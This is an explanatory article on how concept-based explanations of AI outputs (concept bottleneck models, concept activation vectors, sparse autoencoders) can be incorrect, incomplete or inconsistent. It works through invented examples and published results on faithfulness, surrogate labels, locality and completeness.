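# When concept-based explanations of AI outputs are wrong, missing or inconsistent

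## What is a concept-based justification, and how can it fail?

A concept-based justification explains a single output of an AI model in terms of features that a person can name and recognise, which researchers call concepts. When an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra", the justification might be that the picture contains stripes. When a medical model grades a knee X-ray as severe arthritis, the justification might be that the joint space is narrow and the bone has a spur. Most justifications also give each concept a weight, a number for how much it counts towards the output.

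Concept-based explanations are needed because neural networks turn pixels or words into long lists of numbers, called activations, which have no obvious meaning to a reader. The image half of CLIP, a widely used network trained to match pictures with text, has about 86 million parameters (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026, *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*), far too many for anyone to trace. An older kind of explanation, the heatmap, colours in the pixels that mattered most, but Kumar and Ahuja (2025) object in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that it shows only where a model attends, not what it recognises there. Concepts give a user something to check. In a skin-cancer example from *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), a clinician can check whether the lesion really has streaks and, separately, whether streaks should raise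 the probability of melanoma.

Most of the evidence concerns images. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys the largest family of these methods, and more than 80% of the papers it covers use images alone. It counts 2 papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

### Two kinds of method

A developer can build concepts into a model from the start, or can fit them afterwards to a model that already exists.

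The standard way to build concepts into a model is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) put into its modern form. A concept extractor $g$ turns the input $x$ into a short list of scores for how strongly each concept seems to be present. A final classifier $f$ then computes the output from those scores alone, so the whole model is $f(g(x))$. A user can therefore overwrite a score that looks wrong, for example because the model seems to have mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, and let the model recompute its answer. This is called a concept intervention.

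Basing answers on concept scores does not necessarily make a model much less accurate. Koh and colleagues trained the concept-scoring and answer-predicting parts of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) together. On knee X-rays, the CBM was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a four-level severity scale. On photographs of 200 bird species, it was somewhat less accurate, misclassifying 19.9% against 17.5%. But training the parts together can also produce scores that don't match the concepts they are named after, because training favors scores that improve the final answer whether or not they track those concepts. When Koh and colleagues put very little weight on getting the X-ray concepts right, replacing the model's scores with the true values made its severity grades slightly less accurate.

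The best-known way to fit concepts to a network after training is the concept activation vector (CAV), from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues' *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a trained network uses stripes to recognise zebras. She collects pictures of striped things (Kim and colleagues got results with as few as 30) and random pictures. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls this collection the probe dataset. She runs the pictures through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the activations for striped pictures from those for random ones. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. If a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra", the output is sensitive to stripes.

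The procedure doesn't change the network, and the analyst can test any concept for which she can find examples. However, the procedure always returns a direction. Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of images yields a CAV, so they repeat the fit, typically 500 times with new random images, and keep only concepts whose influence on the output stays consistent.

Kumar and Ahuja insist on separating concept bottleneck models (CBMs) from concept activation vectors (CAVs), and they are right to do so when the question is how explanations fail. In a CBM, the concept scores are part of the computation that produces the output. Fitting a CAV doesn't change the network's output, so we can't assume in any given case that the CAV describes the computation accurately.

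Post-hoc CBMs are an intermediate case. As *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) describes, developers freeze a trained network, learn a layer that converts its activations into concept scores, and train a new final classifier on those scores. The result is a true bottleneck, but it is a new model whose outputs can differ from those of the original. The method is attractive because developers can use a separate dataset that already has concept labels, or have another model write the labels, instead of labelling their own data for every concept. In one popular version, summarised in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP scores how well each image matches each phrase.

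Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a common tool for language models, start with no concept names at all. Given $n$ activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$, an SAE computes a much longer list of $m$ feature values. Each is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, passed through a simple function. If that function sets negative values to zero, the example that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives, feature $i$ has the value

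$$z_i = \max\Big(0,\; b_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\, a_j\Big),$$

where the weights $w_{ij}$ and the constants $b_i$ are learned numbers. Training pushes the SAE to rebuild the original activations from these features while keeping nearly all of them at zero for any one input. The reasoning, as *Position* (2025) explains it, is that all the text on the internet may span a great many concepts but a single sentence contains very few. Somebody, or some other model, then looks at the inputs that switch a feature on and gives it a name.

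### Which concepts, and how to detect them

All these methods convert an input into an internal representation, or embedding, and then convert the embedding into concept scores. A bottleneck model computes its output from those scores. In a CAV or SAE explanation, the trained network computes its output without using the scores.

Knab and colleagues point out that the middle step combines two decisions that earlier work had mostly left implicit: which concepts to use and what they mean (concept semantics), and how to connect each concept to patterns in the data (concept grounding). Either decision can go wrong even if the other is sound. A radiologist may choose the right signs for grading a knee, but the detector may confuse bone spurs with artefacts. A detector may also recognise wall colour accurately, even though wall colour is irrelevant to the grade.

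The order can vary too. Some methods start with a list of concept names, written by an expert or a language model, and then find a detector for each. Others, such as SAEs, start with patterns in the data that serve as detectors, and then find names for them. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, rate concepts learned without labels as less trustworthy because nobody controls which ones emerge. That seems fair for detection, but a list written in advance has its own weakness in the choice of concepts, since it can only contain those its author thought of.

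Once the scores exist, a linear final classifier combines them in the simplest possible way. For each possible output $y$ it multiplies every concept score $c_j$ by a weight $w_j^{(y)}$ and adds up the results:

$$s_y = \sum_j w_j^{(y)} c_j.$$

The model returns the output with the highest total. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) defines the explanation of an output as these pairs of weights and scores. The natural measure of a concept's contribution is its weight multiplied by its score.

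### An invented example

A made-up model sorts photographs of rooms into kitchens and bathrooms using three concepts: stove, tiles and bathtub. The weights are (2, 1, −1) for kitchen and (−1, 1, 2) for bathroom. Someone photographs a tiled kitchen twice. The first picture is clear, and the extractor detects the concepts correctly. The second is dim, and the extractor only partly detects the stove and partly detects a bathtub that is not there.

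| Concept | Clear photo: score | Adds to kitchen / bathroom | Dim photo: score | Adds to kitchen / bathroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 1 | 2 / −1 | 0.4 | 0.8 / −0.4 |
| Tiles | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Bathtub | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 / 0.6 |
| Total | | 3 / 0 | | 1.5 / 1.2 |

The model outputs "kitchen" for both photos, so anyone who tracked only its answers would notice nothing wrong. But the main reason is the stove for the clear photo and the tiles for the dim one. The tiles add as much to "bathroom" as to "kitchen", so they can't explain why the model preferred "kitchen". The lead of "kitchen" over "bathroom" also shrinks from 3 points to 0.3. If the model converts totals into probabilities with the softmax function, as models usually do, its confidence drops from 95% to 57%, which would at least be a warning sign if it were displayed.

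A concept intervention helps here. If a user sees the stove and sets its score back to 1, the totals become 2.7 against 0.6. The stove is the main reason again, although the sum still includes a bathtub that isn't there.

### Incorrect, missing, inconsistent

A justification is incorrect when it contains a false statement. In the dim photo, for example, the scores are wrong about what is in the room. The weights can also be wrong. If every kitchen in the training data had tiled walls and no bathroom did, training could have given tiles a large weight for "kitchen", and the model would then rely on a coincidence even if it detected every concept correctly. Bontempelli and colleagues distinguish these faults because they need different corrections. They advise first checking whether the available concepts are good enough to reach the right answer. If they are, the weights need fixing, but if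 they aren't, changing the weights won't help.

A justification has a missing reason when it leaves out something that mattered. Suppose the next photograph shows a kitchen with a refrigerator and tiled walls, but no stove in the frame. The scores are (0, 1, 0) and the totals tie at 1 each. Every score is right, but the model still cannot tell the rooms apart because "refrigerator" is not on the concept list. A real model may compensate by encoding extra information in the scores it does have, which researchers call leakage. The gap is harder to see in a post-hoc explanation. The finished network may have recognised the refrigerator, while an analyst who probes only for stoves, tiles and bathtubs reports that the tiles were the reason.

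A justification is inconsistent when it conflicts with another justification that it should agree with. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists two relevant properties: identical inputs should get identical explanations, and explanations should change smoothly as inputs change. The example of the two kitchen photographs fits poorly with the second property, since a change in lighting replaced one main reason with another. Explanations based on CAVs can conflict even on a single input, because the vectors for one concept can behave differently from layer to layer, as *Explaining Explainability* reports.

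Explanations can conflict without anyone having made an error. In the dim photo, the tiles added most to the kitchen total, but the stove did most to put "kitchen" ahead of "bathroom". In that comparison, the stove counts for 1.2, the tiles for 0 and the bathtub for −0.9. "Tiles" and "stove" are both arithmetically correct answers from the same scores and weights, but to different questions that a user would probably not think to distinguish.

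### Concept accuracy and faithfulness

A justification can be right in two senses. Concept accuracy is how often the reported concepts match what is in the input, and faithfulness is how well the stated reasons match the computation that produced the output.

In the dim photo example, the justification is inaccurate but faithful. The extractor misread the room, but the model did add up 0.8, 1 and −0.3, so a printout of those numbers describes its computation exactly. The post-hoc refrigerator justification is accurate but unfaithful. The wall does have tiles, but the network did not use them. A reader who checks each justification against its photograph will catch the misreading but accept the unfaithful account. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) makes a related distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Its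 example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive reason that the model never used. The paper suggests that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind.

Measuring concept accuracy takes labels. Measuring faithfulness takes some way of getting from the explanation back to the output. Kumar and Ahuja express this as

$$\text{Faith}(E; d, s) = \int d\big(\phi(X),\, s(E(X))\big)\, dX,$$

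where $\phi(X)$ is the model's output for input $X$, $E(X)$ is the explanation, $s$ is a rule that computes an output from the explanation alone, and $d$ measures the distance between the two outputs. A smaller value means a more faithful explanation. They argue that $s$ should be simple, because it stands in for the reasoning a person would have to do to get from the concepts to the answer. If only a second neural network can make that step, the explanation has not explained much.

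For a CBM with a linear final classifier, $s$ is the final classifier and the distance is zero, so Bontempelli and colleagues treat the explanations of such models as faithful by construction. The numbers in these explanations are faithful, but the words attached to them may not be. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept scores back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. If the score labelled "stove" actually rises with warm lighting, an explanation can faithfully report that the stove score contributed 2, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the model saw a stove.

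High concept accuracy gives some protection against this. Koh and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a network that has already been trained, and they found it harder to achieve there than in a CBM. On the bird photographs, linear probes (the same kind of fitted classifier that yields a CAV) got 9% of concept labels wrong, against 3% for the CBM. The 9% figure makes the probes look better than they are, because only about one label in ten is "present", so a detector that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The F1 score separates the methods better because it gives no credit for correct "absent" answers. The probes scored 0.77 and the CBM scored 0.92.

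The vocabulary in this literature is not settled. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer "faithful" if its scores match the true concepts on the task at hand, which is the same as concept accuracy. So when a paper describes a model as "unfaithful", the word may mean that the model misreads its inputs or that its stated reasons are not its real ones.

### What makes test data "curated"

Figures like that 3% come from curated data, which here means data with clean inputs, concept labels that people agree on, and concepts already known to be relevant to the task. Koh and colleagues' two datasets show how much work this curation takes and how far it falls short.

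Koh and colleagues left out knee X-rays that failed quality control. Two radiologists had graded the severity of each knee, and a third had settled certain disagreements. The concepts were 18 signs that radiologists use to assign the grade, so they were clearly relevant. Koh and colleagues dropped 8 of these, including all the signs for cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training data and so was too rare for the model to learn. The resulting model can be highly accurate about the ten remaining concepts, but it can never give a cyst as a reason.

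The bird labels needed more cleaning because each came from a single crowdworker, not a bird expert, and people disagreed about, for example, whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species, which cut the list from 312 to 112. The vote removes a lot of noise, but it makes the labels describe the species rather than each photo. A crow whose wings are out of sight is still labelled as having black wings, so a model can score well by recognising the species and predicting its usual attributes. Koh and colleagues acknowledge the exceptions (hidden parts, and differences by sex and age) and call their intervention results on these birds optimistic for this reason.

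Much of the field's evidence comes from this dataset, known as CUB. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on CBMs and found it in 72 of them. They also audited the ten most common datasets and found noisy concept labels in six, missing labels in five and subjective concepts in eight. They could not check the knee X-ray dataset for noise. All ten had at least one of these problems. For most of them, it is also unclear which concepts are relevant to the task or whether the list is complete. High concept accuracy on these curated datasets therefore means agreement with labels that are themselves approximate.

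Research settings differ most from ordinary use in their inputs, which are also what researchers control best. Zhang and colleagues note that most evaluations of CBMs use clean benchmark images. In the deployed systems they model, developers fit every component on clean data and then freeze it, so the system processes its first blurred or noisy image only after people have begun relying on its explanations.

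## How can the concepts be wrong when the answer is right?

A photograph in a dataset usually comes with its right answer, such as "kitchen" or a bird's species, but rarely with concept labels, so developers tend to judge a concept-based model by its answers. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that developers can learn very little from the answers about the concepts in post-hoc CBMs, which are built on a finished network.

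### Random concepts can give right answers

Schmalwasser and colleagues built post-hoc CBMs whose concepts meant nothing. Each "concept" was a random direction in the network's activations, scaled to length one, and they trained only the final classifier, a single linear layer. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the same network with no bottleneck. Post-hoc CBMs with real concept names were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random directions, whether the names came from Broden (a collection of images with concept labels), a knowledge graph or a language model. The pattern was the same on bird photographs and two other datasets.

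A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network produces just two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and prefers "kitchen" to "bathroom" by the amount $a_1 - a_2$. Someone inserts two random directions and names them "stove" and "bathtub":

$$\text{stove} = 0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2, \qquad \text{bathtub} = 0.8a_1 - 0.6a_2.$$

The names are arbitrary, but these are two equations in two unknowns, so the scores still contain everything that the activations did. Solving them gives

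$$a_1 - a_2 = -0.2 \times \text{stove} + 1.4 \times \text{bathtub}.$$

A final classifier with the weights −0.2 and 1.4 gives the same answer as the original network on every photograph, but its explanation for "kitchen" will often be a bathtub.

Real networks produce hundreds or thousands of activations. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves that with a random linear concept layer, the expected error in imitating the original classifier falls steadily as concepts are added, and reaches zero once there are as many concepts as activations.

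Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that far fewer can be enough, because the activations that real images produce vary in many fewer ways than their number suggests. Their proof covers the simplest case, in which all the activations lie in a flat subspace of $m$ dimensions. It goes as follows:

1. Any vector of activations can be written as $a = Uz$, where $U$ is a fixed matrix and $z$ is a list of only $m$ numbers.
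2. The random extractor multiplies the activations by a random matrix $P$ with one row per concept, so the concept scores are $c = Pa = PUz$.
3. If there are at least $m$ concepts, the matrix $PU$ almost certainly loses no information, so $z = (PU)^{\dagger}c$, where $\dagger$ marks the matrix that undoes the multiplication.
4. Multiplying $z$ by $U$ gives back the activations, and multiplying those by the original classifier's weights $W_g$ gives back the original scores for each answer:

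$$W_g\,U(PU)^{\dagger}c.$$

The matrices in front of $c$ multiply out to a single matrix, so an ordinary linear final classifier can do the whole reconstruction. Its weights look like any other list of concept weights.

Activations probably lie on a curved surface rather than a flat one. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for smooth surfaces, a known result on random projections, still applies. The number of random directions it requires grows in proportion to $m$, but only logarithmically with the number of activations. Recovering the activations may then take a nonlinear classifier. The flat case still seems to be a fair guide, because when Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a linear decoder to rebuild the activations from the random scores, its error fell steadily as they added concepts.

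Random concepts still worked when Schmalwasser and colleagues applied a penalty that pushes the final classifier's weights towards zero. Such a penalty might be expected to block the trick, because it makes the classifier use fewer concepts per answer and reconstruction generally needs many at once. The concepts in a trained extractor may still be meaningful, but a developer can't find out from the accuracy of the answers.

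### When the concept examples come from other images

An extractor that somebody has trained on real concept examples can still be wrong on the task. A developer who wants a "striped" score for bird photographs, but has no bird photographs with that label, may learn it from Broden's pictures instead. The extractor then learns what stripes look like there. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a result from the theory of domain adaptation to limit how badly this can go:

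$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d + \Omega + \lambda.$$

Here $J_{\text{task}}$ is the average error of the concept scores on the task, and $J_{\text{aux}}$ is the same error on the borrowed images. The term $\hat d$ measures how different the two sets of images look to the network, and $\Omega$ allows for the limited number of examples. Finally, $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error any extractor could make on the two sets.

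Only $\hat d$ needs a new measurement, and it takes no concept labels for the task. The developer runs both sets of images through the network and trains a simple classifier to tell from the activations which set an image came from. If that classifier is wrong in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, then

$$\hat d \approx 2(1 - 2\varepsilon).$$

A classifier that does no better than a coin toss has $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so $\hat d$ is 0 and the move adds nothing to the limit on the error. A classifier that is wrong 10% of the time gives $\hat d = 1.6$, which adds 0.8 to the limit. One that is never wrong adds 1. The formula then guarantees nothing, because scores between 0 and 1 can't be off by more than 1 on average.

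The estimate is more useful for comparing datasets than for guaranteeing a particular level of error. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained extractors on each of four sets of synthetic images, tested them on all four, and found a correlation above 0.9 between $\hat d$ and the loss in concept accuracy. With real images from Broden and the bird dataset CUB, the correlation was above 0.85, but two datasets gave them few pairings to compare.

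Schmalwasser and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as negligible because they assume that a concept means the same thing in both datasets, but in their own test on birds they had to match CUB's "upperparts" with Broden's "body", which is a loose fit. A classifier that sorts images by their source can't detect such differences in meaning. Even when the meanings agree, one linear extractor may not fit both sets of images well.

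### When another model writes the labels

A developer can avoid borrowed images by having another model produce surrogate labels for the task's own images. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) trains the extractor to produce scores that follow the pattern of CLIP's. *VLG-CBM* uses Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text prompt names, and counts a concept as present if the detector finds it with enough confidence. A developer can also ask a model that reads both images and text whether the concept is there, and use its probability of answering "yes" as the label.

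All these labels contain mistakes, but how much harm they do depends on where the mistakes fall. Take a single concept. Let $c^*$ be its true label in an image, $\tilde c$ the surrogate label and $\hat c$ the extractor's score. For a linear extractor and the usual training objectives, training is finished when the remaining gaps between scores and labels show no relation to any activation $a_j$:

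$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c - \tilde c)\,a_j\big] = 0.$$

The extractor would also be the best one for the true labels if the same equation held with $c^*$ in place of $\tilde c$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves the condition that Schmalwasser and colleagues derive:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c^*)\,a_j\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } j.$$

For the extractor to learn the right concepts, the errors in the labels must be uncorrelated with the activations. Suppose the labelling model writes "boat" whenever an image contains water. Some activations respond to water, so the false labels correlate with them, and training cannot separate the mistake from the signal. The extractor learns to report water as "boat", and training on more images with the same mistake reinforces the error. If the false labels were random, no activation would predict them, and they would average out.

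Random mistakes do not fit the condition exactly, because they correlate with any activation that tracks the concept. If one label in four flips at random, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it, so the errors are negative where the concept is present and positive where it is absent. Training then pulls the scores towards 0.5, but they stay on the correct side of it, which is enough for a yes-or-no decision.

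### A test where the true concepts are known

To measure these errors, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, the synthetic dataset from *Explaining Explainability*, because they knew exactly which concepts each image contained. Its simpler version has ten concepts (three colours, four shapes and three textures), which combine into 36 classes such as "red striped triangle". They trained a small network on images with several objects, froze it, and built post-hoc CBMs to classify images with a single object.

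The borrowed-image case used four sets of concept examples to train extractors. One came from the task itself. Two similar sets had images of several objects, where either all the objects or at least one had the concept. The fourth set contained abstract patterns that looked nothing like the task. The surrogate-label case used labels from CLIP, Grounding DINO and DINOv3 (another image network), as well as true labels with 25% flipped at random.

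They then fed each extractor's scores to two classifiers. The first was the usual final classifier, which learned its own weights. The second applied the true rule linking concepts to classes, so it could not adapt to scores that represented something other than the concepts.

| Source of examples or labels | Agreement with training labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Answers right, trained classifier | Answers right, true rule |
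|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Similar images, all objects share the concept | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Similar images, at least one object has it | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Abstract patterns | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels, 25% flipped | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP labels | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 labels | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
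| Grounding DINO labels | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The extractor that learned from abstract patterns passed both checks a developer would normally run. It was 98% accurate on held-out patterns, and the trained model got every answer right. But on the task, the extractor's concept accuracy was only 77%, and applying the true rule to its scores identified the object just 21% of the time. The trained classifier had learned to get the right answers from scores that no longer measured the concepts they were named after.

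Flipping a quarter of the training labels did almost no damage. The extractor still matched the true concepts 98% of the time, and it agreed with only 75% of its training labels, as expected, because the rest were wrong. CLIP's labels did more damage. The extractor trained on them was right only 56% of the time. An image with one object shows three of the ten concepts, so always answering "absent" would have been right 70% of the time.

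In the last row, the extractor gets 85% of the concepts right, but the true rule gets only 4% of the answers right, when guessing would get about 3%. This is partly because a class needs its colour, shape and texture all to be correct. With ten concepts per image, an accuracy of 85% means 1.5 mistakes per image on average. If the mistakes were independent, all ten concepts would be right in only about 20% of images.

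That still leaves a gap between 20% and 4%, probably because the two measures use different information. Concept accuracy depends only on whether each score is above or below a cut-off, while the true rule seems to depend on which scores are highest. Blank attributes alone can't explain the gap, because a rule that guessed the ones the extractor left out would be right at least one time in six.

The second row of the table supports this. Concept accuracy was 70%, no better than answering "absent" every time, yet the true rule got 99% of the answers right. That can happen if a red object scores 0.4 for "red" and 0.1 for each of the other two colours. All three scores are too low to count as "present", but the highest one is correct. With Grounding DINO the reverse probably happened, with most scores falling on the correct side of the cut-off but the highest-scoring colour, shape or texture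 often being wrong. A developer who checked only concept accuracy would therefore rank Grounding DINO's labels well above DINOv3's, although the true rule gives the opposite ranking.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation, at 0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they call it the preferred choice on this criterion. But the differences are tiny, and the ranking is the exact reverse of the one given by the results under the true rule. The correlation helps explain why surrogate labels mislead an extractor, but I would not use it to choose a labelling model. Calculating it also requires the true concept labels that surrogates are supposed to replace.

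Comparing directions is no safer, because quite different directions can apparently sort the same images in the same way. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the angle between each learned concept direction and the true one. For the extractor that learned from flipped labels, the two were almost at right angles (a cosine of 0.02, where 1 means identical), although its scores were 98% accurate.

Coloured shapes on a white background are an unfair test for models that learned from photographs, and Schmalwasser and colleagues blame this mismatch for Grounding DINO's failures, although it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly. But even on the CUB bird photographs, the errors of all three labelling models correlated with the network's activations. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) reports a similar gap between answers and concepts on Shapes3d, another synthetic dataset, where a label-free CBM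 reached an F1 score of 0.96 on the answers but only 0.57 on the concepts. A CBM with human labels for every concept scored 0.99 on both.

### Concepts read from the wrong part of the image

A concept score can also have the right value for the wrong reason. Extractors are trained on labels such as "white tail", which record that the bird has a white tail but not where the tail is. Sinha and Zhang point out that nothing in standard training ties a concept to a region of the image. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from a concept embedding model, a variant of the CBM that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. The model correctly detected a lamp's shade, but the strongest evidence for it was on the stem. It also correctly detected a cat's leg, but based on the background.

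*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) tested how common this is. The first tests used synthetic images in which each of up to eight positions held either a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent, so using the rest of the image could not help an extractor identify the shape at a given position. Every extractor reached perfect concept accuracy. Raman and colleagues then left the relevant shape untouched and searched for changes to the rest of the image that would move that shape's concept score as far as possible.

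Raman and colleagues' search for worst-case images could move the scores, which run from 0 to 1, by at least 0.4 on average in every model and by more than 0.9 in models with seven layers. Deeper networks did worse even with the same number of parameters, although this pattern did not hold for a simpler type of network. The images the search finds may be unlike anything a user would submit. A gentler test compared real images that shared the concept in question but differed in others. Once the training data included half of the available combinations of concepts, the largest change in this test was 0.06 on the synthetic images and 0.14 on photographs.

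Their test on photographs is easier to interpret. They blacked out the part of the image that a concept refers to and measured how much the concept's score changed, then repeated this with an unrelated part blacked out instead. If the extractor relies on the right part of the image, the score should change a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

| Photographs and model | Change when the relevant part is hidden | Change when an unrelated part is hidden |
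|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB), standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds (CUB), label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO), standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |

On the birds, it made almost no difference which part was covered. In one photograph the model still predicted the tail's colour after the tail was covered, and Raman and colleagues conclude that it was inferring the colour from the head or body. Because black patches are unusual in photographs, they repeated the bird test with patches of average colour and got similar results. On the everyday scenes, where the concepts were separate objects such as bowls and spoons, covering the relevant object made more difference.

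Newer designs don't clearly solve the problem. Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models and a probabilistic variant of the CBM, partly because both were harder to mislead on the synthetic images. But on bird images, hiding the relevant part changed their scores by only 0.035 and 0.008, again almost the same change as hiding an unrelated part caused.

A theorem in the same work shows why correlated concepts invite this behaviour. Suppose an extractor already knows some concepts perfectly and wants to predict another one without looking for it. It has $s$ clues, each of which applies to at least a fraction $\beta$ of images and, when it applies, is wrong at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. The extractor can then keep its error to

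$$\varepsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The second term is the chance that no clue applies, if the clues occur independently. With five clues that each apply to half the images and are wrong 5% of the time, the error is at most about 8%. An extractor could therefore report tail colour with 92% accuracy without using the tail.

Bird species provide many such clues, and using them raises a model's concept score on CUB because researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same concept labels. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these shared labels with the original labels for each photograph and found that they agree only about 82% of the time. A model that reported just what an annotator saw in each picture would therefore score about 82%. Koh and colleagues' CBM scored 97%, which suggests that it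 partly recognised the species and filled in that species' usual features. The original labels contain some mistakes, but agreement rose only to about 84% when the researchers compared just the labels that annotators were most certain of.

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to name the species from the original concept labels alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used concept-based models exceed 70%. The labels are noisy and leave out shades that a model can detect, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, but the gap is large. To find out where the extra information came from, they restricted an extractor so that each concept score could depend on only one small patch of the image. The accuracy of species predictions from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the extractor often used patches of the head to score concepts about the body, wings and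 tail.

A justification can mislead even when its concepts are correct, because it may present an inference as an observation. A birdwatcher who sees only a crow's head can infer that its tail is black, and will nearly always be right. But a reader who sees "black head, black wings, black tail" will count three pieces of evidence where the model may have used one. The inference is also most likely to fail on an unusual bird, when a reader would most want to know what is in the picture.

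Corrections become unreliable for the same reason. Saralajew and colleagues point out that the final classifier learns what a score means from the scores it receives in training. If the "curved beak" score has been tracking the species, the final classifier treats it as evidence about the species. A user who looks at the beak and corrects the score is then changing a number that the final classifier doesn't use as a measure of beak shape.

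## What happens when the concept list leaves out the real reason?

An extractor can report only the concepts on its list, even if it detects every one perfectly and in the right part of the image. If the real reason for an output isn't on the list, usually the model becomes less accurate, a related concept appears in the explanation instead, or information about the missing concept leaks into the scores of other concepts.

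### Where concept lists come from

Many concept lists come from experts. Koh and colleagues' knee concepts, for example, were signs that radiologists use. Such a list leaves out things that affect the model but not the diagnosis. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) studied a network trained to detect collapsed lungs using only front-view chest X-rays. Their method identified "lateral view" as the main problem in all 150 of the side-view mistakes they examined. It could do so only because they had put "lateral view" on the list; a list of disease signs would have left it out. People may also suggest the concepts they already suspect, a risk of confirmation bias that Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*.

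Existing labelled datasets save experts' time, but they cover only the concepts their makers needed. Abid and colleagues took many of their general concepts from Broden, a dataset full of everyday objects and materials. They added eight concepts for skin photographs and used the combined list to explain a skin-disease classifier's mistakes. Sometimes the explanation was "water" or "ashcan". Abid and colleagues suspect that these concepts resemble skin textures that were missing from the list.

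Language models can propose concepts for almost any task, but only concepts that people can put into words. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) adds that another model must then be able to recognise them, which is a problem in specialised fields. CBMs built this way are still less accurate than ordinary networks, which the paper takes as a sign that their concept lists are incomplete. That is probably part of the explanation, although poor concept detection and a simple final classifier would also lower accuracy.

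Methods that look for patterns in the data or in a network's activations don't need anyone to think of the concepts first. Naming what they find is difficult, though. Knab and colleagues note that these methods can return hundreds or thousands of features, which is a lot for people to inspect. The methods can also miss concepts. Yeh and colleagues' version favours concepts that occupy part of an image, such as an animal's head or the grass, so it seems likely to overlook properties of the whole image, such as dim lighting.

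### Measuring completeness

Completeness is how far the listed concepts suffice to determine the output. Yeh and colleagues measure it by checking how well a network can do its job from the concept scores alone. They split the network into an early part, which produces activations, and a late part $h$, which turns activations into an output. They compute the concept scores $v(x)$ from the activations, then train a small extra network $g$ to rebuild the activations from the scores. Finally they feed the rebuilt activations to $h$ and count the correct answers. The completeness score is

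$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r},$$

where $f$ is the whole network, $y$ is the right answer and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The symbol $\sup_g$ means that $g$ should be the best possible reconstruction. A score of 1 means that nothing useful is missing, and 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing.

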